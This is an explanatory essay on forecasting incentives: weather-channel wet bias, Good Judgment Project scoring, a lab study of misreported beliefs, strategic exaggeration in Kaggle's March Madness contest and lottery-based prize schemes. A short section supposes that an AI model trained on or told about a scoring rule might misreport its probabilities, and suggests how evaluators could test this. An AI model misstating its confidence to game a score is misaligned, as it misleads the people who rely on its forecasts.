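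A study in Kansas City found the opposite error. In 2007 a fifth-grader, Stefanie Eggleston, had to track the weather for a week as a school assignment. PRI's *Bad weather* (2008) recounts that she and her father then recorded the 10 p.m. forecasts of all the local stations for seven months. When the stations gave a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time. *Frickin' Freakonomics* (2008), a post on the blog Bad Mom Good Mom, objected that the published account did not explain its statistics and that a badly placed backyard thermometer could have distorted the temperature results. A thermometer error would not affect the rain figure, but that figure comes from one family's records in one city.

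The family also asked the stations how they judged their forecasters. According to an account quoted on Overcoming Bias, every manager and meteorologist said that accuracy mattered, but no station kept a record of its forecasts or compared them with the weather over a long period. One manager said that presentation mattered more than accuracy in hiring. Forecasters at such stations were not rewarded for calibration and lacked the records they needed to improve it.

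Other evidence points to exaggeration. Chad Myers, a CNN meteorologist who had worked at several local stations, said that news directors there often told meteorologists to hype a storm to attract viewers (MPR News, *CNN*, 2016). UC Davis' *Weather watchers* reports that students found most of five Sacramento broadcasters forecast larger temperature changes than occurred. This could be showmanship, but overconfidence would lead to the same mistake.

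### Did the audience cause the bias?

Silver's explanation is that viewers notice unexpected rain more than unexpected sun. If it rains on a picnic after a dry forecast, they blame the forecaster, whereas an unexpectedly sunny day is a pleasant surprise. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told Silver that if its forecasts had no bias "we'd probably be in trouble". Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, reprints the remark from Silver's article. Rose's remark is the best evidence for Silver's explanation, because he knew how the company worked and had little reason to invent an embarrassing motive.

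Rose had earlier given Bickel and Kim a more technical account of the channel's forecasting procedure, in December 2007. Forecasters changed a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing probabilities directly. Software then adjusted the underlying numbers as little as needed to fit the new description. A day counted as dry if the chance of rain was no more than 29%, and the software seemed to treat all such days as nearly the same. Bickel and Kim therefore suggested that the low-end bias could be a by-product of the editing tool.

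Both accounts may be true. The tool may have originally overstated the chance of rain, and the company would have had little reason to fix it if people complained about surprise rain but rarely about surprise sunshine.

The Weather Channel's forecasts were too dry seven days ahead and too wet eight days ahead. The software probably caused this more than any wish to please viewers, who would hardly want opposite errors on consecutive days, and the channel's forecasters rarely edited forecasts beyond six days.

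The seasonal data also fit poorly with the idea that fear of ruined picnics drove the bias, which should then be larger in summer. In Bickel and Kim's data, one-day forecasts were too high by 6.4 points in the warm months and 1.4 in the cool ones, but in the larger 2011 study the figures were 0.6 in the warm months and 3.2 in the cool ones. "Commercial" is also too broad a label for the cause, because CustomWeather was a commercial company too and its forecasts were too dry at every lead time. Its customers were often other businesses, which may react differently from television viewers.

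According to ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019), Silver's comparison of commercial and government forecasts drew on an analysis by Eric Floehr, who was also an author of the 2011 study. Floehr found that The Weather Channel and AccuWeather regularly overstated the chance of rain, while the National Weather Service's forecasts were closer to what happened. The 2011 study's averages are less favorable to the service, partly because of its blank forecasts.

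All these studies are observational. None compares forecasters who had the same information, software and rounding rules but different rewards, and none records what the forecasters privately believed. The avoidance of 50% is the clearest case of misreporting for an audience, because the company gave a reason for it. The wet bias at low probabilities is probably partly due to the audience too, but the data cannot show how much. The dry bias in Oklahoma City shows that depending on viewers does not always lead forecasters to overstate the chance of rain.

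### Who benefits from a wet bias?

A wet bias might be good for viewers. Curry, a climate scientist, describes it as a precaution that reflects what users care about, because getting soaked is worse than the small nuisance of carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Someone who reads "5%" as "it won't rain" may be better off with a forecast of 20%.

But people differ in how much they lose by protecting themselves from rain or by being caught in it, and an honest probability lets each of them allow for that. Suppose someone loses *C* by taking protection and *L* by being caught without it. If the probability of rain is *p*, their expected loss from going without protection is *pL*, so protection is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. For someone who thinks one soaking is as bad as carrying an umbrella on ten days, the threshold is 10%.

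If The Weather Channel forecasts a 20% chance of rain on 100 days when the real chance is 5.5%, this person carries an umbrella on all 100. With an honest forecast they would leave it at home and get soaked five or six times, which is as bad as carrying it for 55 days. The bias nearly doubles the inconvenience. It leaves everyone with a threshold between 5.5% and 20% worse off, but doesn't affect people with lower thresholds, who carry an umbrella either way, or higher ones, who leave it at home either way.

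A false alarm can also be expensive. NextTV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?* describes a day when local forecasters predicted downpours for a Texas Rangers baseball game. Thousands of fans stayed home, but only a shower fell, and the team estimated that it lost $250,000.

Users could in principle correct a biased forecast, but Bickel and colleagues doubted that many would know how. They would have needed to know that a same-day forecast of 20% meant about a 5% chance of rain, that a day-ahead forecast of 70% meant an 84% chance, and that a week-ahead forecast of 60% carried very little information. A broadcaster who worries about viewers getting caught without umbrellas can instead give the honest probability and advise them to take one.

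The National Weather Service doesn't sell advertising, but concern for its reputation has also led it to withhold uncertainty from the public. In April 1997 it predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52 feet. According to Silver's article, the service's past errors implied about a 35% chance that the water would go over the levees. The forecasters left this out because they feared that the public would lose confidence in them. The river reached 54 feet and damaged more than three-quarters of the city's homes. If residents had known the probability, they could have weighed the cost of sandbags against the damage from a flood.

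### Why publishing a score is not enough

Anyone could have scored The Weather Channel's forecasts with a proper scoring rule, as Bickel and Kim did. The same-day forecasts had a Brier score of 0.095, and replacing every 20% with 5.5% would have improved it to about 0.089. That improvement of 0.006 would be worth the risk of angering viewers only if the company cared a great deal about its Brier score.

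Viewers would not easily notice the improvement either. *Broadcast Meteorology and the Supply of Weather Forecasts*, an economic study of television weather, starts from the premise that consumers have difficulty judging the quality of news. A published score would help only if viewers, advertisers or station managers acted on it, and in Kansas City the managers did not collect the data. A proper scoring rule has little influence on forecasters who are paid for something else, or on AI companies that compete for users' votes.

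## The US intelligence tournament and the Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a four-year tournament to find better ways of forecasting political and economic events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Unlike television forecasters, the contestants had no audience to please. Five university-based research groups recruited forecasters, combined their answers into one probability for each question, and competed for the best Brier score.

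The Good Judgment Project, run mainly from the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) explains how. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tournament's four seasons lasted about nine months each and had 85, 114, 147 and 136 resolved questions. Half of the questions stayed open for 82 days or more.

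### Daily scores and skipped questions

Forecasters could update their forecasts as often as they liked while a question was open. If they made no update one day, the project carried their last forecast forward. It computed a Brier score for each day, averaged the daily scores to score the question, and then averaged the scores across questions. It used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scored 0.02 for that day if it happened and 1.62 if it did not. A forecast of 50% on a yes/no question always scored 0.50.

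A simple average of this kind would reward people for waiting until the answer was nearly known. So for the days before a forecaster's first forecast, the project entered the question's mean score among active forecasters in the same experimental group. For example, say a question is open for 100 days, the event happens, and the group's mean score is 0.40. A forecaster who waits until day 81 and then says 95% would score 0.005 if only the last 20 days counted, but scores about 0.32 when the group's mean fills the first 80. Someone who says 70% from the start and moves to 95% on day 81 scores 0.145.

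Forecasters who skipped a question altogether received the group's mean score for it. Without such a rule, they could improve their averages by choosing easy questions. Sempere points out in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* that someone who wants a low average Brier score should avoid uncertain questions, even when they know the exact probability. A forecaster with an average of 0.20 on the tournament's scale would expect to worsen it by answering any question with a probability between about 11% and 89%.

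The project's rule gave forecasters no reason to skip a question just because it was hard. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* expects an honest answer to score 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the forecaster learns nothing more about the outcome from the others' reports, they expect anyone who reports *q* to score worse by 2(*q* − *p*)². Answering therefore looks at least as good as accepting the group's mean, however uncertain the event is.

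But forecasters who thought that the others knew more could expect a better score by skipping a question. Someone who had never followed Italian politics might expect 0.50 for answering 50% on the Berlusconi question but 0.40 for skipping it. This rule gave an abstention an average score, whereas accuracy counts it as an error. Forecasters could therefore admit ignorance with little penalty, although they also got credit for knowledge that they did not have. They did skip questions, with the average forecaster answering 48 in the first year and 65 in the second.

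The Brier score is strictly proper for a single forecast, but averaging it over days can also undo this property if a question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose a question is scheduled to run for 100 days, and the event has a 20% chance of happening on day 50 but can't happen on any other day. If it happens, the first 50 days determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only half, and the forecaster can report 0% without penalty for the other half. The daily average therefore penalizes overstating the probability less than understating it, and the best report for the first 50 days is 33% instead of 20%.

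As with the weather services' skill scores, the problem is that the outcome changes how much a forecast counts. An organiser can fix it by dividing by the number of days originally scheduled and scoring the days after an early close as zero. Forecasters who never update are unaffected, because their one forecast makes up the whole score either way. Forecasters in the project averaged fewer than two forecasts per question, so the flaw probably mattered little for most of them.

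### What the forecasters competed for

The project paid forecasters for taking part, not for being accurate. Those who answered at least 25 questions a year received $150 after the first year and $250 after the second, plus $100 if they were returning from the previous year. Accuracy earned them status, through leaderboards that displayed the best Brier scores in each experimental group. The top 2% could become "superforecasters" the following season. Superforecasters worked together in elite teams, and the project paid for them to travel to workshops after the second, third and fourth seasons.

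Trying to finish in the top 2% is different from trying to minimize one's expected Brier score. Witkowski and colleagues cite the project as a contest that selects its top scorers by a proper scoring rule but is still not incentive-compatible. Sempere notes that forecasters are more tempted to exaggerate when there are fewer questions. A season had about 100 questions, so a gamble was less likely to succeed than in a short contest, but forecasters still had an incentive to exaggerate.

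Each team's score was the median of its members' Brier scores. The project chose the median over the mean to encourage harmony, since one member's disastrous forecast would then hardly affect the team's score.

### Training, teams and markets

The project also ran experiments on its own forecasters. In the first year, it randomly assigned 2,246 participants to different kinds of training and ways of working. Probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some shared information and arguments in teams.

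The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question. Lower scores are better.

| Way of working | Year 1, no training | Year 1, probability training | Year 2, no training | Year 2, probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 | not tested | not tested |
| In a team | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

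Probability training improved these scores by 0.03 to 0.05, and working in a team rather than alone improved them by 0.06 to 0.08. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues also compared scores within each question. Both effects remained, as they did under the log score and another proper scoring rule. Team members had received extra instruction in how to discuss forecasts, so some of the benefit of teams may come from that instruction.

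The superforecasters did much better, with a score of 0.19 in the same two weeks. In the second year, the project had put the 60 best performers from the first year into five teams of 12. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Because the project chose them for their past results and left no comparable group of top forecasters in ordinary teams, the comparison can't separate the effects of their ability, their teammates and their new status.

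None of these comparisons tested an incentive scheme. Forecasters with and without training, alone and in teams, all had the goal of minimizing their Brier score and received the same payment for taking part. Teams also had a shared score and ranking, but the project did not test the effect of these separately from that of teamwork.

The comparison with prediction markets was closer. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) covers more than 2,400 participants and 261 events over two seasons. The project randomly assigned people to a market, which ranked them by earnings, or to a "prediction poll", where they stated probabilities and were ranked by Brier score. Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, says in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction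 Markets* that markets should in theory "always win".

Market prices beat a simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the project gave more weight to recent forecasts and successful forecasters, and adjusted the pooled probabilities. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

This experiment varied the reward, but it also changed how people expressed their views, how much they could see of other people's views, and how the project combined them. It therefore compares two whole systems and does not isolate the effect of ranking by Brier score. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had the same people both trade in a market and state probabilities. Combining the two gave better forecasts than market prices alone, so the stated probabilities contained information that market prices lacked.

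In the fourth season, the project's markets used an automated trader, a program that always offered to buy or sell at prices based on the log score. A forecaster who bought enough contracts to move the price from $50 to about $60 would gain roughly $4,500 in play money if the event happened and lose roughly $5,500 if it didn't. These amounts are 25,000 times the change in the log score when a forecast moves from 50% to 60%. Someone who traded once and cared only about expected earnings would do best by moving the price to the probability they believed. But the project ranked traders by their final balance, and each had started with only $10,000, so one large bet could decide a trader's rank. Rankings in the markets were less stable from season to season than rankings in the polls.

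That season the pooled forecasts of ordinary forecasters scored 0.215 in the market and 0.203 in the team polls. Superforecasters scored 0.173 and 0.156. The difference between markets and polls was small enough to be due to chance. The superforecasters' advantage was too large for that, and it appeared in both systems even though the ordinary groups had three times as many members.

### How the organiser extremized pooled forecasts

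The project's adjustment of pooled probabilities was a form of extremizing. If *p* is the average forecast, the extremized forecast is

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

An exponent *a* of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a larger exponent moves it further from 0.5. With *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 2, the result is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

Extremizing can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose an event starts with an even chance, and two forecasters each find a different, independent piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew both pieces would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or about 84%. Neither forecaster is underconfident given what they know, but their average is, because it stays at 70% and doesn't combine their evidence. If both had relied on the same news report, 70% would be right and extremizing would be a mistake.

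*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) adds a second cause, which is that the probability scale stops at 0 and 1. Suppose the right answer is 95%, and half the forecasters err downward by 10 points while the other half err upward by the same amount. Those who err downward say 85%, but those who err upward can't go above 100%, so the average is 92.5%. Random error therefore pulls the average toward 50%. The median forecast does not have this problem, but it too can fail to reflect that people know different things.

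Satopää (2014) describes another approach, which averages the logarithms of the odds and then extremizes the average by an amount estimated from data. Unlike an ordinary average, the result can be more extreme than every individual forecast, as in the example with two pieces of evidence.

The project estimated its exponents from earlier seasons. For the fourth season it used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters, which would turn a 70% forecast into about 78% and 75%, respectively. The lower exponent would make sense if superforecasters shared more of their information, but Atanasov and colleagues do not test that explanation.

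Extremizing an average forecast can make sense even when the individual forecasters are overconfident, because they can be overconfident in opposite directions. The individuals here were overconfident. Of the forecasts they gave as 100% early in a question's life, only about 70% proved correct. But if one person says 95% and another says 45%, their average is 70%, which may understate what they know between them.

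The formula also assumes a starting point of 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that, strictly speaking, the adjustment should move a forecast away from the prior probability, the one people would give without their special information. Suppose an event usually happens 10% of the time, and two forecasters independently find evidence that raises their estimates to 30%. Combining the evidence gives about 62%, but the formula with an exponent of 2 lowers the forecast to about 16%. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the exponent gives the organiser one more number to adjust. Estimating it from past seasons, as the project did, at least prevents an organiser from choosing it after seeing the results.

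The gains were useful but smaller than those from choosing good forecasters. In the fourth season, a simple average of the superforecasters' forecasts scored 15% better than the project's full method applied to ordinary teams, which implies a score of about 0.17. Applying the full method to the superforecasters lowered their score to 0.156, an improvement of roughly a tenth. Extremizing accounts for only part of that improvement, because the full method also drops old forecasts and gives better forecasters more weight.

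The project reported the extremized probability because it believed this was more accurate, and it scored its forecasters on the numbers they had entered. By contrast, a contestant who exaggerates to reach the top 2% reports a number they don't believe, and the organiser doesn't know how much to correct it.

Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which a simple average is more accurate when forecasters strategically exaggerate than when they report honestly. They also note that better methods, including extremizing, consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can take advantage of honest reports. The project's extremizing exponents were above 1, so its pooled forecasts were still too cautious on average before extremizing, but this does not show that every forecaster was honest.

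### How people respond to a proper rule

The tournament can't show whether Brier scoring made people honest, because no group was scored with an improper rule and there was no record of what forecasters privately believed. Laboratory experiments can avoid the need to know people's private beliefs by giving them the probability they ought to report.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, did this with students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, students learned the chance that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and then had to state the chance that it had selected the red urn. The honest answer was the number they had just seen.

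Each student could win a prize of $8. A student who reported a probability *q* that the urn was red won with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it was red and 1 − *q*² if it was blue. Economists call this the binarized scoring rule, which turns the Brier score into a lottery. Because the prize is fixed, honesty is the best strategy for anyone who wants the best chance of winning, even if they dislike risk.

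Danz and colleagues told all the students that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning, but varied how much else they explained. About 60 students took part in each version. The table shows how often their reports differed from the probability they had been given.

| Information about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
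| Only that accurate reports are best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a description of how the draw works | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Also the chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Those chances and a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Showing students the exact incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. When the probability was not 50%, these students' false reports moved toward 50% more often than toward the nearer extreme. In another version, students learned their chances of winning only after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

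The scoring rule may explain this. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% can report 70% instead. This lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. The second change may appeal to someone who worries about the bad case, or who doesn't weigh the two cases by their probabilities. Overall, misreporting by ten points lowers the chance of winning only from 84% to 83%.

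The calculator reduced false reports, which suggests that some students had trouble combining the two chances, but that doesn't explain all the false reports. Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people a choice between pairs of lotteries with the same chances of winning, without asking them to report a belief. When the chance of red was 20%, 51% of them chose a pair closer to the middle than the one with the best overall chance. Many people apparently prefer to be protected whether or not red comes up.

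A false report can also change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on confidence and competition. Without the detailed incentives, men rated their chance of winning a tournament 15 percentage points higher than women rated theirs, after adjusting for performance. With the detailed incentives, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance.

The experiment compared different explanations of the same proper rule, so it does not show that proper rules are worse than improper ones. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper rules did better. A separate *Replication Report* confirmed the bias toward the middle, but it used the original data and so adds no new participants. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, later compared several payment schemes with simply asking people online,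 and found that the schemes' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data.

Unlike the students, the Good Judgment forecasters had to work out a probability rather than repeat one. Their individual forecasts were overconfident on average, the opposite of the students' bias. They may have wanted the same safety as the students, but other errors or the competition for status could have outweighed that wish.

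### Systems trained on a score

The experiment involved no AI systems, and its result may not carry over to a model trained directly on a proper score. Training adjusts the model to improve its average score, which doesn't require the model to read a table of payoffs or understand why honesty is best. Training also doesn't sacrifice average score for protection in the bad case unless developers build that preference into the reward.

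But modest misreporting worsens the expected score only slightly, and this can affect training. Suppose the right probability is 80% on every question, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 70%. The honest forecaster's expected advantage is only 0.01 per question on the single Brier scale, and luck can easily hide it. The advantage becomes twice as large as its typical random error only after about 250 independent questions. A Good Judgment forecaster could not have reliably learned from one season's scores that honest reporting does better. A model in training may see many more questions, but it also has to learn which ones deserve 80%. The models that Turtel and colleagues trained on proper scoring rules were still imperfectly calibrated, and nothing in their experiment suggests that a human-like desire for safety was the cause.

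A model that first sees the scoring rule in its instructions is more like the students. It has to interpret the rule and decide how to respond, and it may have picked up human habits from its training text. Evaluators can't predict such a model's behavior from the Pittsburgh result, but they could test it with the same design. They could give the model questions with known probabilities, explain the payoffs in only half of the trials, and measure how far its reports differ from the known probabilities in each half.

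## Kaggle's basketball contest and the problem of prizes for first place

The Good Judgment Project rewarded its best forecasters mainly with status. Kaggle, a Google-owned website that hosts data analysis contests, pays cash to the top few. Its yearly contest to forecast the US college basketball championship, known as March Madness, began in 2014. The men's tournament has 68 teams, and a team is out after one loss. Before the games start, contestants give a probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairings. Only pairings that are actually played count toward the score, which in the early contests meant 63 games.

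In those years Kaggle ranked entries by their average log score, with the sign reversed so that lower was better. Each team could submit two entries, and only the better one counted. In 2014, 248 teams competed for $15,000 with 433 entries. By 2016 there were roughly 1,500 entries. *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition* lists that year's prizes as $10,000, $6,000, $4,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the first five places.

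These rules weaken the log score's main deterrent, which is that a confident error can ruin an entry, because an entry that finishes last earns the same as one that finishes sixth. The second entry also let teams make some gambles without risk to their better score. Suppose a team thinks a first-round game is even. It can submit two copies of its forecasts, with the game set to 1 in one copy and 0 in the other. One copy is ruined, but the other scores 0.693 better on that game than it would with an honest 50%, which improves its 63-game average by 0.011. In 2015, the team of Arfa (2015) finished 79th out of 341 with a score of 0.480, and the median team scored 0.489. The 0.011 gain is larger than the gap between those two scores.

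### How much luck a winner needs

Michael Lopez and Gregory Matthews won the 2014 contest by combining Las Vegas betting lines with statistics on how efficiently each team scored and defended. To estimate how lucky they had been, they got all 433 entries from Kaggle and simulated the tournament 10,000 times, assuming that their winning entry contained the true probability for every game. Even under that assumption, it finished first in only 12% of the simulations and in the top ten in 44%.

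That is still about 50 times the chance of an entry picked at random. But the assumption favors the winners. When Lopez and Matthews instead took the median forecast of the top ten entries as the truth, their winning entry came first in only 2% of simulations. Contestants who can't count on winning even if they know the exact odds have good reason to look for an advantage elsewhere.

### Betting on single games

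A contestant can seek an advantage by changing a few forecasts by hand. Net Prophet's *To Gamble or Not To Gamble, That is the Question* (2016) describes how Juho Kokkala took another set of forecasts in 2015 and raised Kentucky's chance of winning each of its games to 100%. Kentucky did not win the championship. The unaltered forecasts finished 42nd, but Net Prophet reckons that Kokkala would probably have finished in the top two if Kentucky had kept winning.

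Arfa's advice after the same contest was to "gamble more" by adjusting the forecasts for a few games. Most of the top teams had done this, but so had most of the bottom teams, as one would expect if the gambles spread out the scores without improving the forecasts.

*To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition* simulated 900 contestants who all knew the true odds. One reported them exactly, and the others added increasing amounts of random error. Across 700 simulated tournaments, the contestants with the least error had the best average rank, but the 88 most accurate never won any money. Their forecasts were nearly the same, and in each tournament at least five of the more scattered entries happened to fit the results better.

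In another version, the honest contestant's rivals exaggerated the true odds by different amounts instead of adding random error. The honest contestant then won the most, about $5,000 per tournament, probably because nobody was more cautious, so the honest entry beat the whole field whenever there were enough upsets. Whether exaggeration increases a contestant's winnings therefore depends on what the rivals submit.

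Andrew Landgraf, a statistician who won the 2017 contest against more than 440 competitors, modeled his rivals as well as the games. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said he built one model of each team's chance of winning and another, trained on entries from 2015, of what competitors were likely to submit. He then simulated the tournament and the leaderboard 10,000 times, tried many pairs of entries, and chose the pair that most often put him in the top five.

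Landgraf estimated that submitting his best probabilities would have given him a 15% chance of a top-five finish, and that the two entries he chose raised this to 25%. Some of that gain may come from having two entries instead of one. Both figures depend on his own models, and a single win can't confirm them. He checked his simulated leaderboards against the real ones for 2016 and 2017. The fifth-place score was about what he expected in both years, although more entries did well in 2017 than his model predicted.

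Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* reports that, even with this method, Landgraf gave himself about a 4% chance of finishing in the top three the following year, when only three places paid.

### The change to the Brier score

Kaggle still used the log score when it ran the contest with the NCAA, which organises the championship, and offered $100,000 across the men's and women's tournaments (Google, *One Shining AI Moment*). By 2023 it had switched to the Brier score. The 2024 contest asked for predicted winners instead of probabilities. In 2025 the Brier score returned, 1,727 teams took part, and each entry covered both the men's and the women's games (krishnaura45, 2025, *bracket brain*). In 2026 Kaggle counted only one entry per contestant, which the contestant had to select (*Kaggle Submission Guide*).

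Contestants who described the switch did not give Kaggle's reason for it. One plausible reason is that a single mistake no longer ruins an otherwise good entry. Under the Brier score, a contestant who believes a team has a 70% chance but reports 100% instead gains 0.09 if the team wins and loses 0.51 if it does not. Under the log score, the same contestant gains 0.36 if the team wins and loses an unlimited amount if it does not.

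This helps honest contestants who make a mistake, but it doesn't remove the reason to gamble, because a contestant who cares only about prizes was never much worried about finishing last. Counting one entry instead of two probably matters more, because contestants can no longer back one team in one entry and its opponent in the other. Scoring the men's and women's games together also roughly doubles the number of games, so each gamble matters less. But the field has grown, which makes it more likely that someone's gamble will succeed. *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (LaRock, 2026) reports 3,485 entries.

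At least one contestant still adjusted forecasts by hand under the new rule. *NCAA Basketball March Mania 2023* describes an entry that overrode some of a model's forecasts to make them more extreme and finished with a Brier score of 0.188. The stated aim was a better log score, so the entrant may have been correcting a model that seemed too cautious, not gambling. This is weak evidence about how common gambling is now.

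### How exaggeration wins

Witkowski and colleagues show the problem with two forecasters who predict a single event, where the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. Ann believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and Ben believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, Ben wins if the event happens and Ann wins if it doesn't, so Ann believes she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she believes has an 80% chance.

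The exaggeration worsens Ann's expected Brier score only from 0.16 to 0.1825, but it makes her four times as likely to win.

Ann has to know roughly what Ben will report. If Ben expects her to say 95%, he can say 97%, and they keep raising their forecasts until both report 100% and tie. Neither then gains by backing down, which would cut Ann's chance of winning from 50% to 20% and Ben's from 50% to 10%. The organiser receives two forecasts of 100% from people who are not certain, and picks the winner at random.

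Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed a contest of this kind in which two forecasters care partly about their own score and partly about beating each other. According to Witkowski and colleagues, the pair found that forecasters who want to rank first typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Lichtendahl and Winkler recommended encouraging forecasters to cooperate.

With more contestants, honesty can make winning impossible. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, describe an event with a 50% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 50%, and two rivals say 90% and 10%. One of the rivals always wins, although both are far less accurate. The accurate forecaster could raise their chance of winning from zero to one half by claiming that the event is certain or impossible.

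Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, work out how a prize for first place affects reports when very many contestants all have the same information. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own report, every report is 0% or 100%. Suppose 1,000 contestants all know that an event has a 70% chance. About 700 report 100% and about 300 report 0%, which gives each of them a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning. The winner is one of those who guessed the outcome correctly, so anyone who honestly reported 70% would always lose, despite being well calibrated.

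That result holds only if there are enough contestants to cover the possible outcomes. Three games have eight possible sets of results, but 63 games have about nine quintillion. A contest like Kaggle's is therefore far from that extreme, although a single decisive game near the end of the tournament can come close to it.

In the example with 1,000 contestants, the average report is still 70%, even though no individual report is informative. Exaggeration can therefore harm the ranking without harming the pooled forecast. In the theoretical model by Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), exaggeration even makes a simple average more accurate. Each forecaster in that model has some information that everyone shares and some that is private. Every honest forecast reflects the shared information, so the average gives it too much weight. Competition makes forecasters want to stand out, so they rely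 more on what only they know. That helps an organiser who wants a good forecast from a simple average, but not one who wants to find the best forecaster.

### Why no fixed rule can solve it

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic scheme for picking a winner, one that always picks the same winner from the same reports and outcomes, is strictly incentive-compatible. Under any such scheme, a contestant with certain beliefs can do at least as well by misreporting them as by reporting them honestly.

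The proof is a counting argument. Take one event and hold Ben's report fixed. For each report Ann could make, the scheme determines which of four results applies: she wins whether or not the event happens, she wins in neither case, she wins only if it happens, or she wins only if it does not. But Ann can report any number between 0 and 1, so some different reports must have the same result. If 0.80 and 0.83 do, they give her the same chance of winning whatever she believes, so when her belief is 0.80, she has no reason to prefer the honest report.

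More events do not help. Even with 63 games, there are infinitely many possible reports but only a finite, though enormous, number of ways for a report to win or lose across the possible results.

The theorem allows schemes under which honesty is as good as any other strategy. An organiser who always gives the prize to the same person meets that condition, but learns nothing about who is accurate. The theorem also doesn't establish how far a contestant would stray from the truth, and a small departure may do little harm. But an organiser who wants a guarantee that honesty is strictly better than every alternative must use chance to pick the winner.

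### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues turn each contestant's score into a chance of winning. Their scheme, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), starts by giving each of *n* contestants a chance of 1/*n*. It then adjusts that chance according to how the contestant's score compares with the average of the others':

chance of winning = 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others).

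The score is 1 minus the squared error, so it runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better. The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1. Ann's chance of beating Ben is one half plus half the result of subtracting his score from hers. If both are honest and the event happens, Ann scores 0.96 and Ben 0.99, so Ann has a 48.5% chance of winning. If the event does not happen, Ann scores 0.36 and Ben 0.19, so her chance is 58.5%.

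The table compares an honest report with the exaggeration that worked so well before. Ben reports 90% in both cases.

| Ann's report | Her chance if the event happens | Her chance if it does not | Overall, by her own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

Ann and Ben now both do best by being honest. Their rivals' scores affect their chances of winning, but they can't change those scores, so maximizing their chance of winning is the same as maximizing their own expected Brier score. This holds even if Ann thinks Ben knows more than she does.

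Subtracting the rivals' scores is important. If an organiser instead divided each score by the total, the chances would still add up to 1, but the total would depend on whether the event happens, so contestants would shift their forecasts toward the less likely outcome. Skill scores have a similar problem when their divisor depends on the weather.

However, the better forecaster wins the prize only slightly more often than the worse one. If Ben is right that the chance is 90%, he wins 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions such as treating contestants alike, no incentive-compatible scheme does better for two forecasters and one event. They also show that these schemes can't rank contestants reliably by the log score, because a chance of winning must stay between 0 and 1 and the log score has no lower limit. Kaggle could not have used such a lottery with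 its original rule, but it could with the Brier score.

#### Many events

With many events, an organiser could average each contestant's chances across events and hold one draw. Honesty would still be the best strategy, even if the events were related. But with *n* contestants, no one's chance could exceed 2/*n*. In a contest with 442 entrants, a perfect forecaster would have at most a 0.45% chance of winning, compared with 0.23% for an average one.

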